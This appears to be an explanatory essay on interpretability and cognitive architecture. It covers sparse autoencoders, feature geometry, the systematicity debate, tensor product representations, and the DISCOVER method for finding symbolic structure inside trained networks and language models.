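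Some knowledge that a model clearly has doesn't fit this scheme. Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to get from the vector for a subject, such as a country, to the vector for an object, such as its capital, using one matrix for each relation. This resembles the linear relational embedding that Paccanaro and Hinton designed in 2000, except that nobody had built it into the models. The matrices worked for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives. The difference seemed to depend on how often the two names occur together in the training text.

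Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts a network uses have directions, from a weak version, that some do. There are counterexamples to the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any counterexample is just a concept without a direction. Like Harding, they insist that finding a concept in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it.

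### Extracting a dictionary

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, is meant to find the directions without researchers specifying the concepts first. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up, with several autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

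1. They ran the model on 500 million tokens of web text and recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of 26. Each recording is a vector x of 2,304 numbers.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes the dot product of x with each of 73,728 learned vectors and adds a learned constant to each result. In the simplest design, it then replaces every negative result with zero. The results are the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on.
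3. The second half, the decoder, has a learned direction d for each strength. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. (It also adds one fixed vector.)
4. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce the loss

   |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researchers choose λ to set the balance between them.

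After training, only 80 to 320 of the 73,728 strengths were above zero for a typical token. To interpret a strength, researchers look at the texts that make it high and try to name what those texts have in common. Each entry in the resulting dictionary, with its direction and name, is called a feature.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models. They found features for code that adds numbers, security vulnerabilities, sycophancy, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. To test the bridge feature, they set its strength far above its normal range while the model was generating text. The model's responses then kept returning to the bridge, and when someone asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

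This causal intervention succeeded, since the feature had the effect one would expect from its name. It also suggests how a feature differs from a symbol in a classical program. A programmer who adds GOLDEN-GATE-BRIDGE to a program's memory has to put it in an expression, such as (visited tourist GOLDEN-GATE-BRIDGE), and only rules that match that expression will use it. Strengthening the bridge feature makes the concept more active without specifying how the bridge relates to anything else.

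This kind of editing, called steering, is also less dependable than the example suggests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can change from one layer or language to another, and are rarely exactly perpendicular, so changing one concept may disturb others.

### Concepts that need a circle

Some concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be broken down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude take two dimensions, but each could be a separate feature. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, however, the vectors for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and neither axis of the circle means much without the other.

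A circle suits calendar arithmetic because moving two days ahead is a fixed rotation, as adding 3 was in Paccanaro and Hinton's number task. Engels and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right, and did better on a similar task with months. The researchers changed the vector's position on the circle to that of another day, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so having a representation doesn't guarantee that a model can use it for a task.

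The sparse autoencoders had spread the circle over many features, and Engels and colleagues recovered it by grouping features with similar directions. The order of the days of the week is in how the features are arranged, so someone who looked at them one at a time would miss it.

A circle is continuous, which seems unlike a set of symbols. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Sunday, as if positions between the days stood for times. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

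When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed very little near each day's position and quickly between days. They concluded that the circle works more like seven discrete states. This is fairly symbol-like, because slightly different vectors for Monday have nearly the same effects. It also suggests how a network could avoid the problem that closeness isn't transitive, since whether a vector counts as Monday would depend on which region it is in. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are already discrete, and that a concept such as colour might behave differently.

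### Splitting and merging

A classical program has a definite list of symbols, but the list of features depends partly on how large a dictionary the researchers choose. In feature splitting, a single feature for pets in a small dictionary might be replaced by separate features for dogs and cats in a larger one, and by features for particular breeds in a still larger one.

The penalty on total strength can also merge concepts. Suppose a model has a direction (1, 0) for "animal" and a direction (0, 1) for whatever is special about dogs, so the vector for a dog is (1, 1). Two features with these directions would reproduce it with a total strength of 2, but a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41, so training favours the single feature. The "animal" feature then stays at zero for dogs but still responds to other animals, so anyone who used it to find texts about animals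 would miss those about dogs. This is called feature absorption. In the extreme case, where two features always occur together, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method that only tries to reproduce the vectors can reliably separate them.

### How far to trust the dictionaries

Nobody knows the correct list of features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. Four leading designs of sparse autoencoder all accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the common directions but missed nearly all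 the rare ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also made deliberately weakened autoencoders for real models, by fixing some of the vectors that are normally learned at their random starting values or keeping them close to those values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how easily their features could be interpreted, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing a model's behaviour. Good scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

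Other results support this conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values share only about 30 per cent of their features. It also cites studies in which simpler methods worked better than sparse autoencoders. An ordinary classifier was better at detecting concepts, and prompting was better at steering the model. Another method that worked better was to subtract the average vector for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it, and use the difference as the concept's direction.

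These results count against the dictionaries more than against the hypothesis. Simple averages give usable directions, which is some evidence that the directions exist. But researchers don't have a complete and repeatable list of a model's concepts, which they would need to treat features as the model's symbols.

### What a sum leaves out

Even a perfect dictionary would not solve the problem of word order, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) regard as central in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. The vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum, so no probe of that sum could detect who is chasing whom, and no edit to it could swap the cats and the dogs. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

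A plain sum can distinguish cats as subject from cats as object if each has its own direction. But 20,000 nouns in 10 grammatical positions would need 200,000 directions, and McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models learn so many concepts. If the directions were unrelated, a model trained on a word only as a subject would also have no direction for it as an object. A tensor product representation avoids this by building each combination from a vector for the word and a vector for the position.

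Separate concepts would also make it hard to apply a rule like the one that turns (chase cats dogs) into (flee dogs cats). Each animal would have one direction as the chaser and an unrelated direction as the animal that others flee from, so the network would have to learn the connection between the two separately for each animal.

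## How can vectors be combined into structures?

A network that gives cats-as-subject and cats-as-object unrelated directions could be able to represent one but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that this possibility ruled out connectionism as a theory of the mind. They applied the argument to Hinton's proposed role-specific units. If "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" are separate features without parts, they are no more related to each other than to "has a handle". Someone could then be able to think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, and nobody seems to be like that.

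### The systematicity argument

The full argument has five steps.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. A network whose representations lack constituents can't explain systematicity.
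4. A network that does have such constituents and processes merely implements a classical symbol system.
5. Connectionism is therefore either wrong about the mind or a theory of how a classical mind runs on neurons.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first step by imagining someone who learns English from a phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this in their grammar, although they do in their vocabulary, since someone can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals are systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

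They also argued from the unlimited number of sentences a speaker could in principle understand, but connectionists denied that people have unlimited capacities. The argument from systematicity does not assume this, because it concerns short sentences that everyone understands.

To explain the second and third steps, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape. There, "A and B" physically contains A, and one rule copies out the first part of any expression of this form. The network has a node for "A and B" and another for A, with a connection that lets the first excite the second. The first node has no parts, even though its label does, and the network would run in the same way if somebody changed the labels. A designer could include this inference and leave out the one from "A and B and C" to A, or allow such inferences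 only from an arbitrary set of premises.

Making each node a pattern over many units doesn't help, because the parts of a pattern needn't stand for the parts of a thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that it isn't enough for a connectionist to stipulate that every network with a node for "John loves the girl" has one for "the girl loves John". They said a theory must include a mechanism that enforces this, and that the only known one was a classical architecture.

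They did not object to using networks to implement that architecture. Such a network would show how a brain could run a symbol system, but it would not replace the classical theory any more than a theory of molecules replaces geology.

The third step is a problem for connectionism only if networks lack constituents. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had been trying to represent structure in networks since 1981. But nobody had given a general account of how to do it.

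### The binding problem

The technical obstacle is the binding problem, which is how a network can join a filler to its role, or a value to a variable, and recover the pairing later. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square next to a blue circle switches on all four units, as does a blue square next to a red circle, so the network cannot tell the two scenes apart. Neuroscientists face the same question about the brain, where different cells respond to colour and shape.

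Separate slots solve the problem for a single structure. For a pair of letters, a network could have one group of units for the first letter and another for the second. But if the network has to hold the pairs *ab* and *cd* at once, the first group contains a mixture of *a* and *c*, and the second a mixture of *b* and *d*. The pairs *ad* and *cb* would produce the same mixtures.

### Tensor products, with numbers

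Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general solution, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r is a table containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r:

(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢ × rⱼ

To represent a whole structure, the method makes one such table for each filler and its role, then adds the tables. The sum is a tensor product representation.

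Let cats be (2, 0), dogs (0, 3), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. The plain sum of cats and dogs is (2, 3) whoever is chasing whom. Adding the role vectors as well doesn't help, because the total is then (4, 3) for both sentences. The tensor products do differ:

```
"cats chase dogs"

cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object      sum
  2   2              0   0             2   2
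  0   0              3  -3             3  -3

"dogs chase cats"

dogs ⊗ subject     cats ⊗ object      sum
  0   0              2  -2             2  -2
  3   3              0   0             3   3
```

Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. We can find the subject of the first sentence by taking the dot product of each row with the subject vector. The top row gives 2×1 + 2×1 = 4 and the bottom row gives 3×1 + (−3)×1 = 0. The result, (4, 0), is twice the vector for cats because the dot product of the subject vector with itself is 2. Dividing by 2 gives exactly (2, 0). The same steps with the object vector give (0, 6) and then (0, 3), the vector for dogs.

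The second sentence gives (0, 6) for the subject and (4, 0) for the object, so dogs and cats have swapped roles. Unbinding can also find the role of a given word. The dot product of cats with each column of the first table is (4, 4), which points in the same direction as the subject vector, so cats is the subject.

A network can apply a rule to the whole table without recovering the fillers. Changing the sign of the second number turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa, so changing the sign of the table's second column turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". The rule that turns (chase ?x ?y) into (flee ?y ?x) requires this exchange of roles, but it also has to replace the verb. The operation is the same for wugs and gorps because it acts only on the roles.

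This code avoids the problem with role-specific units. Cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are now related, since both are products of the same vector for cats. Any filler can also combine with any role, so a system with these four vectors can build both sentences.

### When unbinding fails

Unbinding was easy in this example because the subject and object vectors are perpendicular. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, even if they are not perpendicular.

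Suppose the object vector is (1, 0) instead, which is independent of (1, 1) but not perpendicular to it. The table for "cats chase dogs" now has the rows (2, 2) and (3, 0). Unbinding with the subject vector gives (4, 3), and dividing by 2 gives (2, 1.5), which is cats plus half of dogs. To recover cats exactly, we need to unbind with a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. The vector (0, 1) meets both conditions and gives (2, 0), which is cats.

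If the role vectors are dependent, there may be no such vector. In the extreme case, subject and object are both (1, 1), and both sentences have the rows (2, 2) and (3, 3). A less obvious case keeps the original roles and adds a recipient role with the vector (2, 0), which is the sum of the subject and object vectors. Any vector whose dot product is 0 with both subject and object must also have a dot product of 0 with recipient, so no vector can pick out the recipient alone. Cats as recipient gives the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), and so does cats as both subject and object, so the code can't distinguish cats that receive something from cats that chase cats.

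Role vectors of N numbers allow only N independent roles, but a system can use more if it tolerates some error. Smolensky calculated that with random role vectors, the interference between two roles is proportional to 1/√N. According to his formula, a system with 1,000 numbers per role vector can hold about 40 bindings before the total interference is as large as the right answer. He considered this estimate very conservative, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The number of bindings has no fixed limit, but each new one makes all the answers a little less accurate.

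Slots are a special case of this method. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the table for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). Its columns are the vectors for cats and dogs, side by side. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier network codes for structure were special cases too. For example, Touretzky and Hinton's production system represents letter triples with a tensor product that has most of its entries thrown away.

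### Sentences inside sentences

In "Mary doubts that cats chase dogs", the filler of one role is itself a sentence. A tensor product representation can encode this by multiplying the table for the inner sentence by a vector for the role "thing doubted". Unbinding that role returns the table, and a second unbinding returns cats. Hinton and colleagues wanted a reduced pattern that could stand in for a whole sentence and later expand into it. The tensor product makes the expansion precise, but its pattern is larger than the original.

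The inner sentence takes 4 numbers in our example, and binding it to another role of two numbers gives 8. In general, if a filler has F numbers and each role has R, binding the filler through d levels of roles gives F × R^d numbers. With 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, one level takes 1,000 numbers, two take 10,000 and five take 10 million. Items at different depths also have different sizes, so they can't be added directly.

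Smolensky's scheme for trees gives each position in the tree its own independent role vector. He proved that taking a tree's left or right branch and joining two trees into a larger one are then linear operations. These are the basic operations of Lisp, and a network can carry them out without inspecting the tree's contents. But the number of positions can double with each extra level, so trees of unlimited depth need vectors of unlimited length.

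A limit on nesting depth may be realistic, since most people can't follow "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which has only three levels. But they easily follow a chain such as "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", even when it continues for several more steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that nesting itself doesn't make the first sentence hard.

### Holographic reduced representations

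Tony Plate, who had been Hinton's student, found a way to stop the growth. His holographic reduced representations, developed in the 1990s, bind two vectors of the same length into a third vector of that length. Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*, describe them as essentially contracted tensor products. The method replaces the tensor product with circular convolution:

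(f ⊛ r)ₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ × rₖ₋ⱼ

The positions wrap around, so the last position comes before the first. Convolution adds up the table's entries along each wrapped diagonal. In a two-by-two table, it adds the top left entry to the bottom right, and the top right to the bottom left. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2 − 3, 2 + 3), or (−1, 5), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2 + 3, −2 + 3), or (5, 1). The two sentences still get different vectors, and each takes two numbers instead of four.

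The disadvantage is that unbinding is only approximate. To recover a filler, the system convolves the sentence vector with the role vector, taking the role's numbers in reverse order around the circle. With only two numbers per vector, which is far too few for this method, unbinding the subject from (−1, 5) gives (4, 4), which has the same cosine similarity to cats as to dogs.

The method works much better with long random vectors. For a three-word sentence and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the recovered vector typically has a cosine of about 0.5 with the right word's vector and within a few hundredths of zero with any other word's. The system then needs a clean-up step, which compares the noisy vector with every vector in a stored list and returns the closest. The sentence still takes only 1,000 numbers, whereas a tensor product of two such vectors would take a million.

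Clean-up can recover only vectors that are on its list, so to get an exact copy of an inner sentence, a system has to store that sentence separately or recover its words one by one. Clean-up is also less reliable when words with similar meanings have similar vectors, because even a little noise may make it return "cat" instead of "dog".

### The wider family

Plate's method is one of a family called vector symbolic architectures, which all assign vectors to symbols and have one operation for binding two vectors and another, usually addition, for combining several bindings. In some versions, every number in a vector is 1 or −1, and binding multiplies the numbers in corresponding positions. If cats is (1, −1, 1, −1) and subject is (1, 1, −1, −1), the bound vector is (1, −1, −1, 1). Its dot product with cats is zero, so the bound vector is not similar to its filler. Multiplying it by subject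 again gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which is cats. The recovery is exact when a vector contains one binding, but when it contains several, the others add noise. Piantadosi and colleagues report that architectures of this kind can encode trees, graphs, logic and complete programming languages.

The major members of the family are special cases of what McCoy and colleagues call a linearly transformed tensor product representation:

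W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here W is a fixed grid of numbers that multiplies the entries of the table, and b is a fixed vector. W adds up the diagonals for circular convolution and keeps only one diagonal for multiplication position by position. Any binding that is linear in the filler and linear in the role can be written this way, so researchers can test for one general form when they look for such codes in trained networks. Some systems also round the final sum back to 1s and −1s, which is a nonlinear step.

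The formula also shows where the noise comes from. If W has fewer outputs than the table has entries, different tables must sometimes give the same vector, and no unbinding method can separate them.

### Present or only recoverable?

All these codes let a network build structures and take them apart. However, neither (2, 0) nor (0, 3) appears as a row or column in the table for "cats chase dogs", and philosophers disagreed about whether a network can have constituents if they don't appear in the structure itself.

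In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder (1989) distinguished two ways of building a representation from parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole physically contains its parts, as the written expression "P & Q" contains a P. Functional compositionality requires only reliable general procedures for making the whole from its parts and getting the parts back. Van Gelder developed the distinction in a longer article in 1990.

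Van Gelder's slogan was that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". His example of the functional kind was a code that Kurt Gödel devised for formulas. If the code for "not" is 3 and the code for P is 5, the code for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 gives three 2s and five 3s, which recovers the codes 3 and 5, even though the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5.

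Van Gelder argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked this class of codes. They had considered only classical expressions, which contain their constituents, and nodes that have no constituents. Tensor products fall between the two, because sentences with similar structures have systematically similar vectors, and a process could respond to those similarities. He acknowledged that connectionists had barely begun to devise such processes, and he thought the best remaining argument for the classical side was that they might be infeasible.

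Fodor and Brian McLaughlin published a different objection in 1990, which appeared again in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991). According to Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), they counted something as a classical constituent of an expression only if it is physically present whenever the whole expression is. Something that isn't present can't cause anything, so a network's processes can't respond to it. In their view, Smolensky had confused representing a structure with having one.

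The sign change in our example is a problem for this objection. It turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" without the vector for cats or dogs appearing at any stage. If the subject had been wugs, the result would have had wugs as its object. The outcome therefore depends on which filler is in which role, which is what sensitivity to structure means. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the four numbers in the table cause everything that happens. They would be right, but the voltages in an ordinary computer also cause everything it does, and we still explain a program's behaviour by its symbols.

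Whether a constituent is present can also depend on the choice of coordinates. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), cats and dogs are the columns of the table. A fixed linear transformation turns that table into the one where they are not columns but can still be recovered. Smolensky pointed out that a purely linear network would behave equivalently with either code, except in how it learns and how damage affects it. It would be odd if constituents had causal powers in one of these networks but not in the other. But most networks contain nonlinear units, and in those the choice of code can change how the network behaves.

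David Chalmers offered experimental evidence in 1990, when he trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by operating on compressed vectors, without first unpacking the words. By 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* appeared, researchers had proposed quite a few models as answers to the 1988 challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work*, Fodor (1997) disputed Smolensky's claim to have solved the problem in principle with vectors that encode trees.

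Aydede thought that both sides were wrong about what makes a system classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined a classical system by two properties: its representations have a combinatorial structure, and its processes are sensitive to that structure. How a physical system achieves these properties is a matter of implementation, so a network that has both is classical even if the constituents of its representations aren't explicitly present and have to be recovered. On this view, van Gelder's distinction is sound but doesn't get connectionists out of the dilemma.

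The 1988 paper only partly supports Aydede. Fodor and Pylyshyn presented their theory as one about the cognitive level, but they also said they took its claims "quite literally". They required the relation between a symbol and the expression containing it to correspond to some physical relation in the brain.

### Do classical systems explain systematicity?

Critics also applied the demand for a mechanism to classical systems. Suppose a program builds each sentence from a subject, the word "chase" and an object, but the only subject it allows is "cats" and the only object is "dogs". Its expressions have constituents in the strictest sense, and it applies its rules according to how those constituents are arranged. Yet it can represent (chase cats dogs) but not (chase dogs cats). In the 1990s, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa and others argued that a classical architecture therefore doesn't explain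 systematicity either.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed that English has sentences of the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. It follows that anyone who has learned this grammar can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Their derivation therefore assumes a grammar that allows the same phrases before and after the verb, which not every grammar does.

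They could answer that a classical theory would need separate lists that serve no purpose to produce a gap, whereas a network of unstructured nodes produces gaps unless somebody prevents them. This is a good defense of classical systems, but it works equally well for tensor products. The simplest tensor-product network multiplies any filler by any role, and its designer would have to add something to stop the vector for dogs from filling the subject role.

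### Which steps survive

The first step holds, with some qualifications about how far systematicity goes. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves discussed idioms as an exception. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't tell you what "kicked the bucket" means.

The second step holds in a weaker form. Related thoughts probably do need to share something that processes can use, but Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't show that it must be physically present as a separate part. They had a stronger case for requiring it to mean roughly the same thing in each thought. Smolensky had suggested that the representation of coffee would differ between a can with coffee and a man with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something different in each premise, it's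 hard to see why the conclusion follows. Smolensky's tensor products do meet this requirement, because the vector for a filler is the same in every role.

The third step is correct about networks of unstructured nodes, but tensor products show that networks needn't be of this kind.

The fourth step depends on what counts as merely implementing a symbol system. A network that builds exact tensor products and applies only exact rules to them seems to do only that. But Smolensky expected a purely classical system to remain brittle even if it ran on a network. He wanted networks to process the whole vector at once, weighing many soft constraints, so that symbolic rules would describe the result only approximately. Tensor products make this possible because a network can also compute with sums that contain too many bindings to unbind exactly, or with a filler vector halfway between those for cats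 and dogs. They don't guarantee that the network will do anything useful with such vectors.

The demand for a mechanism also still applies. Smolensky chose the roles and the method of binding himself, and he judged the learning procedures of 1990 too weak to discover representations of language. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that van Gelder's distinction wasn't the critical issue, and that the common types of network had not yet clearly demonstrated strong systematicity. A network that can represent every combination of filler and role may still learn to use only the combinations in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that being a network doesn't make a system systematic, but having symbols isn't enough either. In both cases, a designer, evolution or learning has to make the system treat a filler the same way whatever its role.

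## Do trained networks build such structures on their own?

Smolensky designed his tensor product codes by hand, but in 1990 he also considered that networks might one day learn to represent language by themselves. He wrote that somebody would still have to explain how they did it, and he expected the explanation to need his kind of analysis. In August 2026, he, McCoy and two other co-authors published such an explanation. They found that a tensor product formula can closely approximate the vectors inside many ordinary networks, including language models, although nobody designed those networks to use one.

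In the talk *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, the Yale linguist Thomas McCoy (2025) had already proposed "vectors that act like symbols" as the kind of system that should represent language.

### Fitting a formula to a network

The method is DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced it in 2019 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector after each one. The 2026 study explains it with a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The network's encoder reads the list and produces a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from this vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies from different random starting values, and all ten reversed every list in the test set. The 64 numbers must therefore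 record which letters were in the list and where each one was.

To find out how, they went through four steps.

1. They described each list as a set of fillers and roles. For Q M Z, the fillers are the letters, and the roles could be first, second and third.
2. They gave each filler and each role a vector of 20 numbers and put these into the linearly transformed formula, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. The summed table has 400 entries, which W and b turn into 64 numbers.
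3. They adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vector for each list was as close as possible to the encoder's vector for that list.
4. They took new lists, gave the decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's, and counted how often it still wrote the whole reversed list correctly. They call this share the approximation accuracy.

The third step uses only the vectors, so it does not directly reward correct output. The formula could match the vectors closely on average but still miss small differences that the decoder needs. The fourth step would reveal this.

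The fit could easily have failed. The version of the formula that worked best has about 27,000 adjustable numbers, too few to store a separate vector for each of the 309 million possible lists of six letters. In the formula, a letter in a given position also contributes the same thing to the vector whatever the other letters are, whereas an encoder made of nonlinear units could make that contribution depend on the other letters.

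### Five ways to describe a position

The fillers in a list are obvious, but there are several reasonable ways to define the roles. McCoy and colleagues compared five, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-sided | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
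| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| No positions | present | present | present | present |

With two-sided roles, the approximation accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent in all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to write the last letter first. Right-to-left and left-to-right roles would have been interchangeable if every list had been the same length, but the lists had between one and six letters, so the fourth letter could be the last, the second from last or the third from last.

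The scheme with no positions assumes that the vector is a plain sum of letters, and it failed badly. The neighbour scheme, which Rumelhart and McClelland used in a 1986 network for the English past tense, also did worse than two-sided roles. The neighbour scheme has 729 possible roles and the two-sided scheme has only 21, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't guarantee a better fit.

### More designs, more tasks

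McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks that copied lists and on networks that interleaved them, taking letters alternately from the start and the end, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They also tested multi-layer perceptrons, which take in the whole list at once, and transformers. Transformers keep one vector for each letter and may never need to pack a list into a single vector, so the researchers added a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder could use only the vector at the first letter.

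This gave 12 combinations of design and task, with ten networks for each. With two-sided roles, the average approximation accuracy was 0.973 for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other 11 combinations. Left-to-right roles generally fit the copying networks better than right-to-left roles did, while the reverse was true for the reversing networks. Neither of these two role schemes worked for most of the interleaving networks.

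Sorting letters into alphabetical order was a useful control because the order of the input doesn't matter for that task. On this task, the scheme with no positions fit all four designs reasonably well. The fits were less close overall, and for the ordinary transformer even the best scheme reached only 0.871. DISCOVER therefore doesn't find the same structure in every network, and its fit isn't always very good.

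### Sentences packed into a full stop

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose which one to compare with the formula. They chose the vector at the full stop because the models they studied pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the full stop is the first token where the whole sentence is available. The seven models were GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b.

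None of these models has a part that reconstructs a sentence from the vector of its full stop alone, so the researchers trained separate decoders to do this at five layers of each model. The decoders reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" without error. Their accuracy was usually above 85 per cent for lists of three to five nouns and above 50 per cent for complex sentences, where every word had to be correct.

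The researchers then gave the same decoders the formula's vectors. Accuracy stayed perfect for simple sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object. For lists, vectors built with two-sided roles did about as well as the real ones. Vectors that used the preceding noun as each noun's role did much worse, even though that scheme has 301 roles and the two-sided one has 12.

For the complex sentences, roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence worked much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective of the subject". This remained true when the researchers trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. A full stop's vector thus seems to store a sentence more as a list than as a grammatical tree. A list is still a symbolic structure, but symbolic theories of language would have predicted a tree.

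### Replacing what GPT-OSS has read

Because the researchers had trained these decoders themselves, the experiment couldn't show that a language model uses the structure. So they ran a larger experiment in which GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's downloadable model, had to produce the answers. The six tasks were arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (from active to passive, from past to present tense, and from statement to question).

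McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula for each of the model's 25 layers. In all of these layers, they replaced the vectors at every token of the problem with vectors the formulas produced, and kept the original vectors for the fixed instructions. The formulas take the tokens and their roles as input but not the answer, so GPT-OSS still had to compute the answer from the replacement vectors.

The best results came from assuming that each token's vector also encodes every earlier token in the problem. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", and the vector at "poet" all five words. Each role combines a word's own position with the position of the vector that stores it, so "spy" has the role "subject noun, as stored at the verb" in one vector and "subject noun, as stored at the object noun" in another. With these roles, accuracy was at most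 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. GPT-OSS got 76 per cent of the syllogisms right and about 94 per cent or more on each of the other tasks.

However, the researchers wrote a separate program for each task to assign these roles. In arithmetic, a digit's role includes whether it has a minus sign and which operators have appeared so far. In the Python task, a letter's role might be "second element of the list y". The researchers had therefore already done part of the work of understanding the problem before the fitting began. The result is good evidence that GPT-OSS can solve problems from vectors with this structure, but weaker evidence that it sorts tokens into exactly these roles by itself. In five of the six tasks, the best scheme also had the most roles. In the sixth, syllogisms, the best scheme had 1,772 roles and still did better than a two-sided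 scheme with 1,956.

### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, researchers should be able to subtract one pair and add another. Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky introduced this edit in 2020 as "constituent surgery". To change the last letter of W X C to D, researchers take the encoder's actual vector, subtract the formula's contribution for C in last place, and add its contribution for D in last place. A network that reverses lists should then output D X W. In the 2026 study, such edits worked almost every time in the networks that handled lists.

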